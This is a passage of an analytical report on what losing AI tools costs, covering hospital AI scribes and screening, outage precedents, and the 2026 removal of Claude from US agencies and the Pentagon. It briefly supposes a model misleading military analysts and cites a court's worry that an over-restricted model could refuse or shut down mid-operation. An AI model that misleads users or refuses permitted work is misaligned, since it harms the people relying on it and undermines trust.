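The effect of losing the software depends on what the screening programme did with the time it saved. If the radiologists spent it on other patients, managers could move them back, and those patients would wait longer. If the programme left posts unfilled as people retired, and a team of ten readers shrank to six, it would need four more radiologists. They take years to train, and a backlog of unread scans would grow in the meantime. The trial did not cut staff, so these are possibilities that a hospital would have to check against its own rota.

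Withdrawing the software would also affect patients directly. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. A programme that went back to double reading would therefore need many more readings and would find somewhat fewer cancers at screening.

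Billing departments may also come to depend on AI. GAO describes newer tools that assign billing codes to a patient's record without a human coder and could replace coders. One developer told GAO that its software had saved the emergency departments of a five-hospital system more than $1 million a year in coding costs. If a hospital made such savings by cutting its coding staff and then lost the software, unbilled records would pile up until it could hire coders. Patients would still be treated, but the hospital would have to pay its staff while its income was delayed.

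### How hospitals work when software fails

Hospitals plan for computer failures, which they call downtime. Wards typically keep a read-only copy of recent patient records on a few designated computers, along with printed forms for notes, prescriptions and test orders. When the main system fails, ward staff switch to the paper forms, and laboratory staff phone urgent results to the ward. Managers postpone operations and appointments that can safely wait. Once the system is working again, staff have to enter everything from the paper forms, which can take longer than the failure lasted.

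Without an AI scribe, the procedure is much simpler, and the clinician just opens the record and types. A failure partway through the day is harder to handle, because a doctor who relied on the recording may have taken no notes and would have to reconstruct a whole afternoon of visits from memory. If the scribe is already off in the morning, the doctor knows to take notes.

Large-scale failures of vital hospital systems give an upper limit for the harm that losing an AI scribe might do. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally disabled Windows computers around the world. Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, one of the five systems in the scribe study, cancelled all non-urgent surgery, according to Healthcare Brew's *Hospital services shut down following CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

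Researchers at the University of California, San Diego later checked scans of hospitals' internet-facing systems for signs of the failure. They reported disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals in *JAMA Network Open* in 2025. About a fifth of the interrupted services directly supported patient care, and most services came back within six hours. CrowdStrike disputed the findings. The scans could show that a service had stopped, but not whether the hospital used CrowdStrike's software.

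In February 2024, criminals broke into the network of Change Healthcare, which passes claims and payments between American insurers and a large share of the country's hospitals, doctors and pharmacies. Its owner, UnitedHealth, disconnected the systems to contain the attack, which disrupted payments to hospitals. When the American Hospital Association surveyed almost 1,000 hospitals in March, 94% reported financial harm and 74% reported direct effects on patient care, such as delays in getting insurers to authorise treatment. The association represents hospitals and was asking for government help at the time, so the survey probably over-represents the worst cases.

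Change's failure is a useful comparison for AI that writes bills. Hospitals could in principle send their claims through a competitor, but most of those surveyed found it difficult to switch because each connection to an insurer had to be set up and tested. Switching took many hospitals weeks, and some borrowed money to pay their staff in the meantime.

Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's computers and demand payment, have caused the most serious harm. Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay of the University of Minnesota compared Medicare patients at hospitals under attack with similar patients elsewhere. Attacked hospitals treated roughly a fifth fewer patients in the first week. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths rose from about 3 in 100 to about 4 in 100. The researchers estimated that attacks from 2016 to 2021 killed between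 42 and 67 Medicare patients.

A ransomware attack can cut off health records, laboratory systems and medical images at the same time, often for weeks. Staff may not be able to see a patient's allergies or the dose given an hour earlier. They would still have all of this information if they lost an AI scribe, so the death figures don't apply to AI note-taking. The figures are more relevant to AI that clinicians use to place orders or summarise a patient's history, as Epic's tools now do, because a clinician without the summary may miss something in the chart, even though the chart would still be available.

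Nobody has published a study of a hospital that withdrew its AI scribe from all its clinicians, or measured how patients fared during an outage. Every estimate of the loss therefore assumes that stopping would undo the effects of starting. To catch problems, UW Health uses data from the previous two weeks to look for sudden shifts in how clinicians use the scribe and how long their notes take, because the supplier can change the software without warning. A hospital could measure the loss directly by running the Wisconsin trial in reverse, taking the scribe away from randomly chosen groups of volunteers for six weeks at a time.

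## Civilian agencies drop Claude within days, February and March 2026

Unlike the hospitals that researchers have studied, several US civilian agencies have had to stop using a frontier model, Claude, that was already in service. The president ordered it, and most of the agencies that gave details moved their staff to a competitor's model within a week. A court suspended the order a month later, and many officials got Claude back.

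### What the president ordered

On February 27, 2026, a little over an hour before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic expired, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. The order allowed a six-month phase-out for "Agencies like the Department of War" that used the company's products "at various levels", according to the text in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. Trump threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during those six months.

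The words "agencies like" left it unclear which agencies had six months to stop using Anthropic's products. O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, took the order to mean that most agencies had to stop at once and only the Pentagon had longer. A Reuters report in Free Malaysia Today, *US state department switches to OpenAI, phasing out Anthropic*, said the six months also applied to other agencies that used the products. The law firm Taft, in *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* (2026), thought the period covered existing uses anywhere in government.

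By early April the administration had issued no government-wide instructions for carrying out the post, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026), so each agency in effect chose its own deadline. Some stopped within days even though they could probably have argued for six months, which suggests that stopping was easy for them or that their leaders were keen to be seen obeying.

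### What each agency did

| Agency | When it acted | What it stopped using | What staff had instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSA | February 27 | Claude on USAi and in its purchasing catalogue | Other companies' models on USAi |
| Office of Personnel Management | Shortly after the order | A Claude tool in early testing | OPM expected no effect on its work |
| Health and Human Services (HHS) | March 2 | The department-wide Claude chatbot | ChatGPT and Gemini |
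| Treasury | March 2 | Mainly Claude Code, a programming tool | OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini |
| State | By about March 2, with custom set-ups to follow by March 6 | Claude in StateChat | GPT-4.1 |
| NASA | Promised to finish within six months | Claude in one pilot chatbot and one planned chatbot | Still under review in early March |

GSA's decision affected the most agencies, because many of them bought or tried Claude through GSA. On the day of the order, GSA removed Claude from USAi, its website for trying out models, and from the Multiple Award Schedule. A GSA official said the same day that Anthropic's $1 OneGov deal was over, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026).

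Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on March 2 that the department would stop using Anthropic's products. A spokesman told FedScoop that the roughly 100 engineers who had been using them had moved to other tools easily and were also testing Grok. The spokesman was unlikely to contradict the secretary, but the claim is plausible, because programmers who change assistants keep the code they have already written and can test whatever the new one produces. The Federal Housing Finance Agency and the two mortgage companies it oversees, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, also dropped Claude.

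The same Monday, HHS told its staff by email that they could no longer log in to Claude and should move their work to another approved tool. In a separate message, it described the shutdown as temporary because it was still waiting for formal guidance. It told the chief information officers of its divisions to find out which of their systems depended on Claude and what could replace it, but not to change anything yet.

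NASA was the slowest of the six. It said only that it was reviewing its AI systems and would meet the six-month deadline. Its most striking use of Claude was at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which announced in January that Claude had helped plan a rover's drive on Mars. That was the laboratory's first AI-planned drive, so its planners presumably still knew how to plan one themselves.

Smaller organisations also stopped using Claude. The International Trade Administration, which had hoped to automate its research reports with Claude, told FedScoop it no longer used the tool. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which had made Claude available to a workforce of nearly 10,000, told Anthropic it was shutting the service down.

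These accounts come mostly from press offices. The departments of Veterans Affairs, Energy, Homeland Security, Labor and the Interior did not answer FedScoop's questions about their plans, so if a replacement went badly in one of them, the public may not have heard about it.

### StateChat moves to an older model

The best-documented switch is the State Department's. Its internal chatbot, StateChat, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the order came on Friday afternoon. Early the next week, Reuters saw a memo telling staff that StateChat would use OpenAI's GPT-4.1 "for now".

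The change also affected employees who had set up custom versions of the chatbot with standing instructions for a particular task. Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* reports that the department asked them to move these to another approved model by March 6, a week after the order. They probably had to retest their instructions as well as copy them.

The replacement, GPT-4.1, also had older training data, which ended in May 2024, 13 months before the Claude model's, according to Defense One's *StateChat users move to older AI model as State dumps Anthropic*. A model has no information about later events unless someone supplies it. An official who asked GPT-4.1 about Syria without attaching a recent document might have got an answer that treated Bashar al-Assad as president, although he had lost power in December 2024. The gap would have mattered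 much less for translating a cable or summarising a report, because the user provides the text.

StateChat users seem to have lost the chatbot for about a working day at most, and the press accounts mention no outage, so the interruption in the first section's cost formula was short. The migration cost was the technical change plus the time staff spent rebuilding their custom versions. The remaining cost was a drop in quality that would last until the department installed a newer model.

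The department has published no figures for any of this, so the following calculation uses invented ones. Suppose that StateChat has 5,000 users and saves each one $10 worth of time a day, or $50,000 a day in total. It is down for one working day, which costs $50,000. Rebuilding 200 custom versions at $200 each costs another $40,000. The older model is a tenth less useful for the next 24 working days, which adds $120,000. The total is $210,000 over five weeks. Having no chatbot for the same five weeks would have cost $1.25 million, about six times as much.

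More than half of the cost in this example comes from the weaker model, and that part grows every day the department keeps using that model. The reduction of a tenth is a guess. The true loss could be close to zero for an office that mostly translates documents, and much larger for people who needed recent facts.

### Why most swaps were quick

Most agencies already had another approved model. A person with direct knowledge of StateChat told FedScoop that the order had proved the State Department right to build it on several companies' models. FedScoop's *HHS rolls out Claude departmentwide* reports that HHS added Claude in December 2025, a couple of months after giving its staff ChatGPT. HHS employees could therefore go back to a familiar tool, and they had been using the department-wide version of Claude for less than three months.

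The work was also mostly low-stakes. An official who gets a poor summary from a new chatbot can read the original document. Some of the sums were small. The State Department's consular bureau, for example, had placed an $18,960 order with Anthropic in February, according to Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump’s directive* (2026).

Software with Claude built into it took longer to change. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which is part of HHS, gave its staff Claude through an internal AI tool called Elsa. NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude* reports that an FDA employee could still use Claude in Elsa just after HHS closed the department-wide chatbot. According to a notice on an internal website, Gemini, which was already in Elsa, would become its main model, and staff were encouraged to start trying it.

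The same employee gave the clearest account of work that might suffer, saying that Claude had "no substitute" for analysing scientific studies, writing regulatory documents or programming in R, a statistical language. The FDA had spent a year training its reviewers to write instructions for the model, and they were finally starting to use it. The employee said that dropping it would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts".

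That was one anonymous person's prediction, made before reviewers had to rely on Gemini. Some of the training would still be useful, since reviewers who have learned to check one model's claims against a study can check another's. But the complaint matters more than a similar one about StateChat would, because FDA reviewers help decide which medicines reach patients. If Gemini was worse at finding problems in a long study, reviewers would have had to spend more time looking for them or risk missing some. No public figures show whether reviews slowed down.

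Anthropic told the court that one of its commercial partners, which paid it several million dollars a year, had replaced Claude with a competitor's model to keep serving an FDA contract. The model might therefore have changed in a contractor's product for the FDA at the same time as in the agency's own.

None of the agencies that described their response had to give up AI. OpenAI, Google and xAI were still willing to supply the government, and OpenAI announced its own deal for the Pentagon's classified network on the night of the order. The episode therefore provides good evidence about switching suppliers but little about giving up AI entirely.

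### A court reverses the order

Anthropic sued on March 9. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction, which blocks a disputed action until the court decides the case. Lin found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about controlling its own operations, it could simply have stopped using Claude. Banning every agency from using it went much further.

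The injunction covered 17 agencies, from the Pentagon to the National Endowment for the Arts (Breaking Defense, 2026). All six in the table were among them. It barred the 17 from carrying out the president's order or keeping in force any instructions based on it. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) did not require anyone to use Claude, so an agency could keep its new supplier if it had a lawful reason.

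The injunction took effect on April 2, after a seven-day delay that gave the government time to appeal. The next day, GSA withdrew its February announcement, restored Claude to the purchasing schedule, and said it would offer Anthropic's models in GSA Chat, its staff chatbot (GSA, 2026). By April 6, federal workers who had lost Claude for Government were receiving notices that they could log in again (Swift, 2026, *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction*).

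Five weeks after the order, agencies had had enough time to change their chatbots, but NASA still had nearly five months left under its own reading of the deadline. HHS had told its divisions to plan replacements but not to make them. The injunction came before many of the harder replacements were due, so the civilian record mostly covers the easy ones.

Agencies regained access to Claude before there was much evidence that they were using it again. OPM staff had access by September, and HHS had an active Claude service by October. The Federal Communications Commission, which was not one of the 17 agencies, ordered Claude in May and July, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). It evidently no longer felt bound by the president's post. The Energy Department's chief information officer said that "everybody wants" Claude.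 It is unclear whether StateChat runs on Claude again, or whether the FDA stopped moving Elsa to Gemini.

On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic again, this time in a final judgment. She called the record the government had submitted to justify its actions "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She also ruled against final orders by eight other agencies, including the Treasury, to stop using Anthropic's products, MeriTalk reports. The Pentagon kept removing Claude, and an appeals court later ruled in the Pentagon's favor under a different law (Law360, *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*).

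The reversal is weak evidence of political protection, because the supplier brought the case and the judge decided it on the supplier's rights rather than on harm to the agencies' work. No civilian agency is known to have asked for an exemption, and the FDA employee who objected did so anonymously. Officials may have complained privately, but they had little reason to risk a public fight with the president over a tool they could replace within days.

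### HHS says that only Claude will do

On October 19, 2026, HHS announced that it planned to give Anthropic a sole-source contract, meaning one that other companies can't compete for. The department called it a short-term measure to keep its existing Claude service running while it prepared a competition. Anthropic's $1 deal was due to end on October 31, and GSA had not yet announced the discounted pricing that replaced it.

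HHS argued that only Claude could meet its needs, which it listed as chat, drafting, summarising, data analysis, access to applications and administrative controls. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told FedScoop that these were fairly general chatbot services (*HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*, 2026). Tillipman said that HHS appeared to be admitting that it depended on Claude, and that avoiding the trouble of switching was not a normal reason to skip competition. If switching had become too expensive or difficult, Tillipman said, the department had negotiated badly despite plenty of warnings.

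The department's conduct in March supports this criticism. It closed its Claude chatbot in a day and sent staff to ChatGPT and Gemini, which do most of the things on the October list. Its argument holds only because it defined the requirement as continuing the existing Claude service, which no other company can supply.

A more practical argument for the award is that without it, HHS might have had to move its staff to a stopgap in November and then again to the suppliers it chose through the competition. Since access returned in April, staff had also had about six more months to build Claude into their work, so switching may have become harder. HHS did not answer FedScoop's questions and has not published an estimate of what switching would cost.

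The planned competition would produce agreements with several AI companies, and the department could order from them as needed. That should make another sudden switch easier if HHS regularly uses more than one of the models. When HHS published the notice, it was unclear whether the competition had started.

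## The Pentagon takes seven months to remove Claude, March to October 2026

Removing Claude was harder for the Pentagon than for the State Department, which moved StateChat to another model within about a working day. Claude was the only frontier model in regular use on the military's classified networks, and the United States went to war with Iran the day after the president's order. The removal took about seven months, roughly five weeks longer than Trump had allowed. The military kept using Claude while preparing the replacements, so commanders did not lose it suddenly.

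### The deadline slips by a month

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the ban on February 27 and gave the department six months, until August 27. On March 6 Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, signed a formal order to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by September 2. The order applied to systems for nuclear weapons, ballistic missile defence and cyber warfare, among others, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Claude was not necessarily running in all of them.

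A second memo from Davies, dated April 2, restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to September 29. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* reports that the two memos are almost identical, except that the second no longer calls Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". The California injunction also took effect on April 2, so Davies may have reworded the order to comply with it. The Pentagon did not respond to Breaking Defense's request for comment.

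| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 27 | Hegseth announces the ban, with six months to comply (August 27) |
| March 6 | First memo gives 180 days (September 2) |
| April 2 | Second memo restarts the 180 days (September 29) |
| May 21 | The Air Force issues its own order |
| July 9 | The Air Force Research Laboratory tells contractors to remove Claude by September 1 |
| September 10 | A senior official says about 90% of the classified work has moved |
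| September 25 | An appeals court upholds the Pentagon's decision |
| October 5 | The BBC reports the Pentagon's statement that it no longer uses Claude |

Passing the order down the hierarchy took much of the time. The Air Force issued its own version, less than a page long, seven weeks after the second memo. By the time the Air Force Research Laboratory wrote to its contractors on July 9, 98 of the 180 days had passed, though some contractors had received an earlier notice. The laboratory gave them until August 1 to report any use of Anthropic's products. It set its removal date four weeks before the department's to leave time for paperwork and contract changes.

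The slipping deadline is weak evidence of political protection. The two memos account for all 33 days between August 27 and September 29, and no command is known to have asked for more time. Users may have complained in private, but the slow paperwork and the court case could explain the delay even if nobody complained.

### Replacing a model on a classified network

The military had to find out where it was using Claude before it could replace it. In February the Pentagon was still asking its commands how much they used Anthropic's products. A command could easily list its own subscriptions, but Claude might also be built into an assistant that a Maven user had set up or into another company's product.

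The military also needed another model on the classified networks. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI signed a deal to supply one, but the model still had to be installed. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic tools then in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that in early June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements. Each model needed security approval and an approved cloud that could run it.

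Engineers then had to connect the new model to software that others had written for Claude. A new model might interpret the same instructions differently, format its answer differently or refuse a request that Claude would accept. A source close to Palantir had described swapping the model as simple, but someone still had to check the assistants and small functions that staff had built on top of it.

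One way to test a replacement is to give both models old cases with known answers. A better score does not guarantee better work, because users have to learn where the new model goes wrong. Lauren Kahn, the Georgetown researcher and former Pentagon official, worried that users would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

A hypothetical example shows how this could happen even with a better model. Suppose Claude misses 10 important details in a batch of intelligence reports, mostly in the translated ones. The analysts know about this weakness, so they reread the translations and catch 8 of the 10. The new model misses only 8 details, but most of them are in tables. The analysts keep rereading the translations, so they catch 1 and let 7 through. Until they learn to check the tables, they let through more than three times as many errors as before.

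No public figures show whether the military made more such errors in 2026. The risk would have been greatest in the first weeks after each change, and greater for people working at wartime speed, who have less time to check a model's answers against the original documents.

### Contractors search their own software

The ban also covered companies that work for the military. At first Hegseth said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The department later limited the ban to their work on defence contracts, so a company that built aircraft parts for the Pentagon could still use Claude in its work for civilian customers.

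To comply, a contractor had to report its use of Anthropic's products through an online form and remove them from its defence work. Breaking Defense explains that the report could be hard to get right because software companies often build on one another's products. An engineer might use a document-search tool every day without knowing that it sends questions to Claude. The contractor would have to ask the tool's maker, who might have to ask its own supplier. Veterans Affairs had used Claude indirectly too, through another company's cybersecurity product.

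Removing the code could also disrupt a contractor's own operations. A contractor that used one system for both military and civilian work had to separate the two or give up Claude in both.

Some companies dropped Claude long before any deadline. Within about a week of the ban, ten start-ups backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures had stopped using it for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. J2's managing partner said that companies with large defence contracts were reading the requirements very strictly. Losing a military contract would cost most of them far more than switching chatbots.

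After the appeals court ruled in September, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to give up Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A ban on one kind of use can therefore lead contractors to stop using a model for work the ban does not cover. The contractors and Anthropic bear this cost, so it would not appear in any Pentagon estimate of what the switch-off cost.

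Contractors reported on themselves, so even an honest company could have missed a tool built into another company's software. The Pentagon's statement that it had stopped using Claude is therefore easier to trust for the military's own networks than for its suppliers' systems.

### The military keeps using Claude in wartime

The war with Iran began on February 28, and the military used Claude in it despite the ban. A source familiar with the work told CBS News that the military mainly used Claude to search large numbers of intelligence reports for patterns and summarise what mattered, faster than a human analyst could. Retired admiral Mark Montgomery told CBS that the military was processing about 1,000 potential targets a day and striking most of them. Montgomery credited AI with work that used to take days of analysis. He was talking about AI as a whole, so his comment does not show how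 much slower the campaign would have been without Claude.

An expert quoted by the radio station WDEZ said Claude's continued use showed how much the Pentagon valued it. Anthropic pointed out in court that the department had labelled Claude a security risk and barred contractors from using it, yet still required Anthropic to supply it for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

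There is a reasonable defence of doing both. Anthropic had testified that it could not change or shut down a model already running on a contractor's classified system. If so, the installed version posed little risk in the short run, and the Pentagon's main concern was what Anthropic might do with later versions. Commanders could then sensibly keep using a familiar model for a few more months rather than go without one in the middle of a war.

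Anthropic also cooperated. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was a priority to keep troops from losing important tools during major combat, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). A supplier that had gone bankrupt or been attacked might not have been able to help.

The Pentagon avoided most of the usual cost of a switch-off by running Claude until the replacements were ready. In the cost formula from the first section, the largest part often comes from the days before a substitute works, and the long phase-out kept the number of those days close to zero. The remaining costs were the engineering work and any difference in quality between Claude and the new models.

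Stanley estimated that the military could not have started moving its Iran work to another model before the second half of April. If Claude had been shut off immediately, on February 27, analysts would probably have spent at least the first seven weeks of the war without a frontier model on classified networks. They would still have had Maven's older software, but people would have had to read many more of the reports themselves.

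That comparison matters for AI safety because a dangerous fault might not leave time for a phase-out. The Pentagon could keep using Claude because its objection was about the supplier's terms and future behaviour. If the model had started to mislead analysts, commanders would have had to choose between losing it at once and relying on it for months while they prepared a replacement.

### An exemption rule with no known exemptions

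Davies's March memo allowed exceptions, but only Davies could approve them. According to CBS News, a request had to concern work that was essential to a national security mission and that nothing else could do. The part of the military making the request also had to submit a plan for managing the risk.

No exemption is publicly known. The Pentagon could have granted some in secret, since the most likely candidates would be classified operations. But if its October statement is complete, none remained in force by then.

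The rule also mattered less than it might seem, because the phase-out in effect gave every user a temporary exemption. A command with no alternative to Claude in March could wait until September to switch. Only commands that still had no alternative at the deadline would have needed to request an exemption, and by then the military had several other models to offer them.

### The strike on a school in Minab

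Claude was part of Maven when a US missile strike on a girls' school in Minab killed about 120 children. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that US officials blamed outdated targeting data, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late that month.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Amodei said in June that a person makes the final decision to strike, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

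The strike gave the military a possible safety reason to stop using Maven, separate from its dispute with Anthropic. No suspension is publicly known, and by September the military was using Maven with new models. A pause would have meant giving up the whole targeting platform for a time, a much greater loss than replacing its language model. It is unclear whether anyone proposed a pause, so the case shows little about how officials would have weighed those losses.

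### Conflicting accounts of when Claude left Maven

On September 10, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said all the work on Maven and other Palantir systems had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

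The BBC reported on October 5 that the Pentagon said its use of Claude had ended, but the BBC's sources said Claude had still been in Maven only days earlier.

Both accounts could be partly true. Michael may have meant that most Maven users had a new model, while some assistants or less common functions still ran on Claude. Or one of the accounts may be wrong. Michael had good access to the facts, but he had led the dispute with Anthropic and had an interest in showing that the military could manage without it. The BBC's sources were anonymous. Michael's 90% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts systems, users or the amount of work.

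The date of Maven's move affects how accurate the February forecasts look. People familiar with the dispute had told Defense One to expect three months or more for a comparable tool, and possibly a year or longer for the whole capability. If Michael is right, Maven moved between late April and early July, roughly two to four months after the order, which fits the shorter forecast well. If the BBC's sources are right, the move took about seven months, which is still consistent with "three months or more" but is a much weaker match.

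The longer forecasts look too pessimistic. The Pentagon said it finished removing Claude in seven months, whereas the head of RunSafe Security had expected that certifying a replacement system would take 12 to 18 months. One likely reason is that OpenAI's models had been approved for Microsoft's secret and top-secret clouds since early 2025. Competitors also had a strong incentive to take over Anthropic's business.

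The forecasts and the outcome may also measure different things. Removing Claude by a deadline does not show that staff could again do everything they had used it for. A team could comply by deleting an assistant it had no time to rebuild, and the Pentagon would count that as a success in its figures.

### Michael's verdict on the change

Michael said the change had "been great". He said Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. If that is typical, switching off Claude did no lasting harm to quality and may have improved it.

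Michael's account should be treated with caution because he described what users had told the department and gave no test results. He also compared newer versions of ChatGPT with whatever version of Claude the military had been using, which was probably not Anthropic's latest. Models improved quickly in 2026, so staff might have been just as pleased with a newer Claude. The benefit may have come from the update rather than the change of supplier.

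Other officials' comments show how hard it is to judge the models separately from the systems around them. One told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer could match four hours of work on government systems. The official attributed the difference to restrictions on GenAI.mil, the unclassified portal, which could not access an email inbox or connect to other software. Claude had never been on that portal, so these complaints do not measure what the military lost by removing Claude.

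Michael said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, whatever its relations with Anthropic. He argued that the leading model can change from one month to the next, or even within weeks, so a military tied to one supplier could be left with a model that had fallen behind. The department now wants several models at once.

Having several suppliers also protects the Pentagon if one of them objects to how it uses AI, because it could move the work to another model already on its networks. Such disputes remained possible after Anthropic left. Scientific American reported that OpenAI, after criticism from inside and outside the company, added limits on surveillance to the deal it had just signed.

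Keeping spare models would also make the next switch-off easier, provided that staff use them often enough to learn their faults. It would not help much if the problem affected every supplier. The events of 2026 tested how quickly the Pentagon could replace one company's model, but the Pentagon never tried to run these systems without a frontier model.

### The appeals court sides with the Pentagon

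Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled against one of the designations in August. The other was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, could review it. The Pentagon's ban therefore survived Lin's ruling.

In March Anthropic asked the appeals court to suspend the designation while the case continued. The judges refused on April 8, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database run by law scholars and students. They weighed a limited financial risk to one company against the danger of judges managing how the department obtained vital AI during "an active military conflict". The refusal came six days after Davies's second memo. If the court had granted the request, contractors would probably have had much less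 reason to start removing Claude.

At a hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of its supplier could justify the decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On September 25 they ruled for the Pentagon, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting.

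The main legal question was what counts as a supply-chain risk. The 2018 law covers the danger that someone will "manipulate" a product so that it stops working as it should. Anthropic said it had no remote off switch for Claude. The majority answered that the company shapes how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version, and that the military cannot keep using an old version forever. The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that the company's motives did not matter, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

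According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Katsas wrote that Hegseth had raised the "deeply sobering prospect" that an AI model with too many restrictions would shut down unexpectedly and an important operation would fail. The majority also accepted a complete ban, because checking each contractor's use of Claude would have been slow, expensive and uncertain. It held that the Pentagon could hear Anthropic's objections after the decision because it needed to act quickly. That last point is hard to reconcile with the military's use of Claude for months after it declared the matter urgent.

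Henderson read the law more narrowly, as covering deliberate sabotage and deception but not a company that openly enforces limits in its contract. She warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

The military's dependence on Claude did not keep the Pentagon from removing it. Troops were using Claude in a war, and the war made judges more willing to leave the decision to Hegseth. Greater reliance on AI also meant that a sudden failure would be more serious. Dependence could still protect a system if the defence secretary wanted to keep it and someone else was trying to withdraw it, because the court's deference to the military would then favour keeping it.

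The removal went ahead despite influential support for Anthropic and disagreement within the administration. Former service secretaries, retired senior officers and former national security officials filed briefs on Anthropic's side. The commanders who used Claude knew more directly what they stood to lose, but they worked for Hegseth. In early September, a top Pentagon official had to reaffirm the ban after comments by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

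On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Since 2018 the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it will probably agree to hear this case. A victory for Anthropic could let defence contractors use Claude again, but it would not necessarily return Claude to the military's own classified networks, where other companies' models have replaced it and the Pentagon could still choose among suppliers.

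## Cheap deals end while staff numbers fall, August to December 2026

Civilian agencies showed in March 2026 that they could leave an AI supplier when the president ordered it. GSA's nearly free deals for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were all due to expire on September 30, which would test whether agencies would also leave a supplier to avoid paying. By early December, no civilian agency was publicly known to have dropped any of the three because of price, though agencies had been paying the new rates for two months at most.

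### What agencies now pay

Seven weeks before the deadline, GSA had not announced what would replace the deals. Birgit Smeltzer, who runs its Office of IT Products, said that prices would "eventually increase" and that some agencies had used the offers to negotiate their own contracts, according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026).

OpenAI was the first to agree to new terms. From October 1, agencies pay half the list price for ChatGPT, charged by the token (a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes). GSA announced that the offer would last 27 months and require no spending commitment. OpenAI also waived its usual fee of $15 per user per month, as Will (2026) reports in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*.

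Anthropic kept its old price for an extra month (Robles, 2026, *Anthropic extends $1 per user OneGov deal by a month*), then began charging by the token too. Google extended its 47-cent offer to November 15 and let it lapse, but two days later GSA's website listed a new end date of February 28, 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). Google would not comment, and no agency is known to have lost Gemini during those two days.

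These were the prices on November 25, according to GSA's *Buy SI* page (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI):

| Product | Price | Until |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | 50% off tokens | December 2028 |
| Claude Enterprise | 40% off tokens | January 2029 |
| Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 |
| Grok for Government | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 |
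| Perplexity Enterprise Pro | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 |
| USAi | Platform fee plus the cost of use | No date given |

An agency that did not want to pay for ChatGPT could still move to Gemini or Grok for less than a dollar. Avoiding the expense will get harder in early 2027, when those offers run out. Gemini's reseller has told customers that renewals will then be priced per user, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026).

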